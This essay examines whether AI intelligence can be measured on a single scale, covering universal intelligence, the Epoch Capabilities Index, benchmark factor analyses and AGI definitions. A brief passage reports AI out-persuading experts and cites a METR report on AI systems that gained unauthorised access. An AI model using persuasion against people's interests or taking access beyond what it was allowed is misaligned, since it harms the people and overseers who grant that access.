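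In 2026 an AI system reportedly won a Metaculus Cup, a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. This counts against the first prediction but doesn't settle it, because winning a single tournament takes luck as well as skill, and the system beat individual entrants rather than a trained team. Combining several people's forecasts usually gives better results than most of them achieve alone, which is presumably why Narayanan and Kapoor mention teams. A fair test would compare an AI system with a trained team on many geopolitical questions and check whether any lead the AI had was large enough to matter.

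In the June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Because these people were experts, the result meets this part of the prediction.

The new donations don't refute the part about self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed an earlier test in which an AI system tried to persuade people to give up a £20 bonus to charity. They objected that people often give to charity voluntarily, so such a test doesn't show that AI could talk them into something dangerous. The same objection applies to the new donations. Giving money to a good cause, which people are usually content to have done, is very different from handing over the password to an employer's network.

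But the result weakens the reasoning behind the prediction. If skilled human persuaders were already close to the limit, nothing should have done nearly three times as well as professional canvassers. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people resist persuasion much harder when their own interests are at stake, and that may be true. But their argument would then rely on that resistance, and no longer on the claim that human persuaders are close to the limit.

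Persuasion is only one way to gain a better position. Another is to gain unauthorised access, and in August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on systems that had done this.

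## Whether one number can measure intelligence

The studies of Swedish politicians and chief executives gave each man one score for cognitive ability. Legg and Hutter's formula gives each agent one number, and the research organisation Epoch AI does the same for language models. Such measures are *scalar*, meaning they place every mind they cover on a single scale.

### What a single scale requires

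A measure that gives each mind a single number puts all minds on one scale, however different they are. If it scores both a chess program and an octopus, one must score higher or they must tie.

A single score also fixes how much of one ability makes up for less of another. Suppose a school adds up its pupils' marks in mathematics and French. A pupil who loses ten marks in mathematics can make up for them with ten more in French, or with twenty if the school counts mathematics double. With a weighted sum, this ratio is the same for every pupil. Other formulas let it vary with a pupil's marks, but somebody still has to choose the formula, and that choice determines how much French counts relative to mathematics.

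Some comparisons don't depend on the choice of weights. If Ann beats Ben in both mathematics and French, she has the higher total under any positive weights, just as a set of options that contains another is at least as good for any goal. But if Ann is better at mathematics and Ben is better at French, who ranks higher depends on the weights.

When abilities are positively correlated, one person is more likely to be better than another at all of them. If ten abilities were unrelated, one of two randomly chosen people would be better at all ten in about one comparison in 512. If two abilities correlate at 0.5, as people's scores on mental tests typically do, whoever is better at one is also better at the other about two-thirds of the time, assuming the scores are jointly normal.

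### Universal intelligence and the reference machine

In the earlier calculation with two environments, agent A earns more than agent B in the simple environment (0.9 against 0.5) but less in the complex one (0.1 against 1.0). The table shows what happens if the two environments swap weights.

| Weights | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple 1/4, complex 1/32 | 0.228 | 0.156 |
| Simple 1/32, complex 1/4 | 0.053 | 0.266 |

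A is ahead by 0.4 in the simple environment and behind by 0.9 in the complex one. So A ranks higher only if the simple environment counts more than 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 times as much.

Legg and Hutter base each environment's weight on the length of its shortest program, which depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a program for chess can take very few bits. Theorists call the idealised computer that runs the programs the *reference machine*.

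Switching machines changes the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million. A difference of only three bits is enough to produce the swap in the table.

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of machine can greatly change an agent's score. AIXI, the ideal agent supposedly at the top of the scale, can score almost as badly as possible if the tester uses a different machine from AIXI's. Any policy that a computer can run, including doing nothing, can score almost as well as possible if the tester picks a suitable machine.

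In one of their proofs, the tester finds out which action AIXI takes first and builds an environment that never rewards an agent that starts with that action and always gives full reward to any other agent. The tester then gives this environment 0.999 of the total weight, leaving 0.001 for all the others. AIXI therefore scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

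Another proof has AIXI start out believing that a particular environment is very likely. In this environment, everything is normal as long as the agent follows a certain policy, but the reward stops forever once the agent departs from it. AIXI then sticks to the policy unless it expects almost no reward from it, so it never finds out whether the reward would really have stopped. The choice of machine matters less for an agent that only makes predictions. A bad choice leads to only a limited number of extra mistakes, because new data keep correcting the agent whatever it does.

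Leike and Hutter also prove that if a rival does better than a policy in one environment, another environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival. So when a test includes every environment a computer could simulate, no agent is at least as good as another in all of them and better in some.

They call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and no sensible tester would use one. But nobody has found an agreed way to identify a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to do so by measuring how easily machines can simulate one another, and showed that his method has no solution. With ordinary programming languages, the formula probably does rank an agent that learns above one that acts at random. It can't settle a close comparison like the one between A and B, because two reasonable testers could choose languages that rank them in opposite orders.

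### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

People sometimes cite the *no-free-lunch theorem* as proof that general intelligence is impossible. According to the theorem, if every possible pattern is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average on cases they haven't seen. For example, suppose someone watches the weather for two days and then predicts whether the third will be sunny or rainy. Of the eight possible three-day sequences, "the same as yesterday" is right in four and "the opposite of yesterday" is right in the other four. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar result for methods of searching for the best solution to a problem.

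The result depends on treating all patterns as equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out how strange this assumption is. Under it, the sky would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue, even if it had been blue for a thousand years.

If every string of bits were equally likely, nearly all data would be patternless. A result in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) implies that at most one random string in 512 can be compressed by even ten bits. Photographs and weather records compress far more than that, and the paper argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure.

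A little structure in the weather is enough to make one of the two rules more accurate than the other. If the two sequences without any change each have a probability of 1/4 and the other six have 1/12 each, "the same as yesterday" is right two-thirds of the time and "the opposite" one-third.

So the theorem shows that no learner is better than another under every choice of weights, which is much like what Leike and Hutter found. It doesn't show that no learner is better across the problems that the actual world presents. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that if the world had no structure, general learning would be futile, which contradicts experience. (This reply uses past experience to defend learning from past experience, a circularity that David Hume identified in the eighteenth century.)

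### The arguments for and against one scale

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine Wired, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that intelligence isn't well defined, especially for comparing species, let alone measurable on one scale.

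A squirrel is better than people at some mental tasks and worse at others. But hardly any sensible weighting of those abilities would rank it above a person, so being better at one task may matter very little. Kelly's argument that intelligence has many dimensions also can't rule out a machine that is better than people on all of them, which would be smarter than people under any weighting.

The best case for a single number is that it can help with prediction. A credit score helps predict who will repay a loan, even though it doesn't measure any single thing inside the borrower. Psychologists who think g is only an index can defend it in the same way. The argument also applies to a single score for AI models, if a model's results on some tests are a good guide to its results on others.

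### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Developers rarely run old and new models on the same benchmarks, because a test that is hard enough for the new ones is hopeless for the old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method that Epoch AI uses to put them on one scale. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

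where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

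GPT-4's rating is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the formula gives scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

The single number fits the data well. It accounted for an average of 81% of the variance in models' results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. These figures somewhat overstate the fit, because Ho and colleagues used the same scores to fit the method. The number also predicted a different measure, METR's time horizon, quite well. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time.

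The published index stretches this scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra listed the model at 167. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so Astra's 11% higher score doesn't mean it is 11% more capable than GPT-5. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, Astra would have scored 67, which is 34% higher than GPT-5's 50.

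Epoch AI says that only comparisons between models are meaningful, but it also says a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The second claim is more doubtful. Gregory Lewis's essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026) argues that the size of each step comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, as it does with IQ. The gap between IQs of 85 and 100 needn't represent the same difference in intelligence as the gap between 115 and 130.

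In Ho and colleagues' data, GPT-5 scores 1.05 units higher than GPT-4 on the index, which corresponds to a time horizon about 48 times as long. Another gain of 1.05 units would multiply the time horizon by 48 again. The same progress can therefore look linear on the index and exponential in hours, and the data can't show which is the true shape of progress in "intelligence".

The index also contains hidden weights. Ho and colleagues point out that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would make it count about twice as much. The set of benchmarks also keeps changing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that seven new ones would feed into the index. Because all the data are fitted together, new results can slightly change an old model's score even if nobody has retested it.

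### One large factor and a smaller one

A single number predicts well only if benchmark scores rise and fall together, and they largely do. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, such as coding and mathematics.

*Principal component analysis*, a relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum is the first component. The second captures as much as possible of the variation that remains. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight.

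The second component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at using computers to carry out long tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues saw the same pattern in their index's prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that required recognising places in photographs.

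In other analyses, the common factor explains more of the variance. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70%, although up to three factors were stronger than chance would produce. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

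*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the highest figure, with a first component that explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. The equivalent figure in people is typically 40% to 60%. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that general intelligence is more real in language models than in humans.

### Why the factor depends on who takes the tests

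Much of that 90% comes from testing old and new models together. Similarly, vocabulary would correlate strongly with shoe size in a mixed group of five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds, because both increase with age.

Suppose there are two equally large generations of models. Within each generation, scores for coding and vision are unrelated, with a standard deviation of 5 points, but the newer generation averages 40 points higher on both. The correlation in the combined group is

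$$\frac{20^2}{20^2 + 5^2} = 0.94$$

The first component then explains 97% of the variance, even though a model's coding score doesn't help predict its vision score once its generation is known. Epoch AI warns of the same effect, which arises because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so progress over time doesn't fully explain the common factor. But this correction doesn't remove differences between models released at the same time, and a company with more money and computing power can build a model that beats rival models at nearly everything.

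He also thinks the factor has been weakening as companies specialise. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models from the year to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. These samples are very small, and no second component passed his test for being stronger than chance. For the most recent period, only four models had enough scores, which was too few to test.

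Krakauer then subtracted the first component from the scores and found that what remained was mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence that models trade one ability against another, but the subtraction itself could produce this result. Subtracting almost the same average from all five scores makes the remainders add up to nearly zero, and if five remainders vary equally and add up to zero, their average correlation must be −1/4. The positive correlations that remained, between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic and short programming tasks, are more informative.

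The choice of tests matters as much as the choice of models. All five of Krakauer's benchmarks consist of written questions, so they can't be used to detect a separate factor for vision or for controlling a robot. Adding a chess test and a chess computer that can't read would weaken the correlation between chess scores and scores on the other tests, because the computer would come top in chess and bottom in everything else.

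### Why it may not be g

Even a very strong factor among models might have a different explanation from g among people. AI developers design each new generation of models to beat the last one on a list of tests, and they train different models on much of the same text. Krakauer mentions both differences from people.

Epoch AI describes two ways the factor could arise. In a "deep" world, improving a single underlying ability improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

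The difference matters for predicting what a model can do on a task nobody has trained it for. A high score on familiar tests is a good sign in the deep world, but in the contingent world it mostly shows where the developer has spent money. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, as Epoch says, because Anthropic's work on coding didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. The truth is probably somewhere between the two, since training on one task often helps with similar ones.

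Krakauer would rather describe how many dimensions intelligence has than look for one general factor. He also objects to testing models without tools such as web search, which he compares to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. The objection is fair for tests meant to show what a model can do in practice. But counting every tool as part of intelligence would mean that the courier becomes more intelligent when she gets her van.

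### Ten abilities with equal weights

Researchers can choose the abilities in advance instead of extracting a factor from scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model and scores each out of 10, so a total of 100 means the system has reached that level.

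| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability, so it ranks higher whatever the weights, but the totals depend on them. If storing new memories counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-4 would score 15 points and GPT-5 would score 32. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, which is reasonable, but nothing in the data shows that hearing should count as much as reasoning.

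*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding the points lets strength in one area hide the complete absence of another. GPT-5 could not store new long-term memories, a serious handicap in almost any job, but this lowered its total by only 10 points. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would reduce the total to zero if any score were zero, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then tie at zero, which hides all the progress between them. People's real needs usually fall somewhere between adding, which makes abilities completely interchangeable, and multiplying, which makes each one essential.

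The scale also stops at 100. A system that knew a thousand times as much as any adult would get no more than 10 points for knowledge. That suits a definition of human-level AI, but it means we can't use the score to compare systems that have passed that level. The score does have the advantage of leaving out at least part of a system's position, because Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch in order to measure the mind rather than the quality of its body.

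### Eighteen scales instead of one

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, keep abilities separate instead of combining them into a total. They wrote guidelines for rating how much a question demands on each of 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds. A rating of 0 means the question doesn't need that ability, and 5 or more is the highest level. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people had agreed on.

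A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, using only questions that place no higher demand on any other scale. For example, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, and it answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the test repeated the hardest questions many times, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Ability depends much less on who wrote the test than an average score does.

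The figure also doesn't depend on which other models take the test, unlike a model's score on a common factor. Zhou and colleagues note that two analyses of language models only months apart found different sets of factors.

A total score doesn't show whether a system has each ability a task needs. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The abilities add up to 9 and the demands to only 5, so comparing totals predicts success. Comparing the profiles scale by scale predicts failure, because the task needs level 4 on the second scale and the system has only level 2. Zhou and colleagues report that such profiles predicted success on individual questions better than other methods did, especially on new kinds of task.

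The drawback is that a set of 18 numbers often can't rank two systems. People also chose the 18 scales and described each level, so the results still depend on the designers, though less on the test and who takes it.

### Whether empowerment escapes the problem

Empowerment is also a single number, but it is not calculated by adding up abilities. It has a meaningful zero, since 0 bits means that the agent's actions make no difference to what it senses. It also does not depend on which other agents are measured. In these ways, it is a better scale than IQ or the Epoch index.

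However, the horizon and the sensors act much like weights. Suppose the courier could wait for her next errand in a side street or at a motorway junction. The table shows how many places she could reach from each.

| Starting point | In five minutes | In an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Side street | 8 places (3 bits) | 16 places (4 bits) |
| Motorway junction | 2 places (1 bit) | 64 places (6 bits) |

The side street is better at the short horizon and the junction at the long one, so these profiles cross too. Averaging over several horizons would give a single number, but someone would first have to choose how much each horizon counts.

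Changing the sensors can also reverse the order. Suppose the courier can tell only which district she is in. If all eight places near the side street are in one district, her five-minute empowerment there drops to 0 bits. If the two places near the junction are in different districts, her five-minute empowerment at the junction stays at 1 bit, and the junction now has higher empowerment at both horizons.

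A real agent's body determines some of these settings, such as whether it has a bat's ears or a person's eyes. The time horizon is harder to settle, because an animal needs both to escape a hawk in the next second and to find food before winter. Whatever the settings, empowerment gives a number for the agent's position, so it avoids comparing different mental abilities mainly because it doesn't measure them.

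### Defensible uses of a single number

Ranking two systems by a single number is safest when one is at least as good as the other at everything that matters, as GPT-5 is when compared with GPT-4. The number then adds little information, but it puts the two systems in the right order. A single number is also a reasonable way to predict a model's average result on tests similar to the ones used to calculate it, or to follow progress over several years.

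When each of two agents is better than the other at something, the weights should depend on what the score is for. An employer who needs someone to write software three days a week and speak to customers on the other two has a reason to give programming ability 60% of the weight. Without a purpose, a researcher can at least report which weights give which result. "A ranks above B if simple environments count more than 2.25 times as much as complex ones" is more useful than either score alone, because readers can decide whether they accept the condition.

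Claims such as "twice as intelligent" require a true zero, which neither IQ nor the Epoch index has. Claims that intelligence is speeding up require a scale on which equal steps represent equal differences in intelligence. An index can show that progress on that index has sped up, which is how Epoch AI interprets changes in slope, but a different scale for the same abilities might show no acceleration.

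An overall score is also a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A model weak at vision and everyday reasoning but excellent at breaking into computers could have an unremarkable overall score. Epoch publishes a separate index for cyber abilities, and a company deciding how much access to give such a model should look at the cyber index first.
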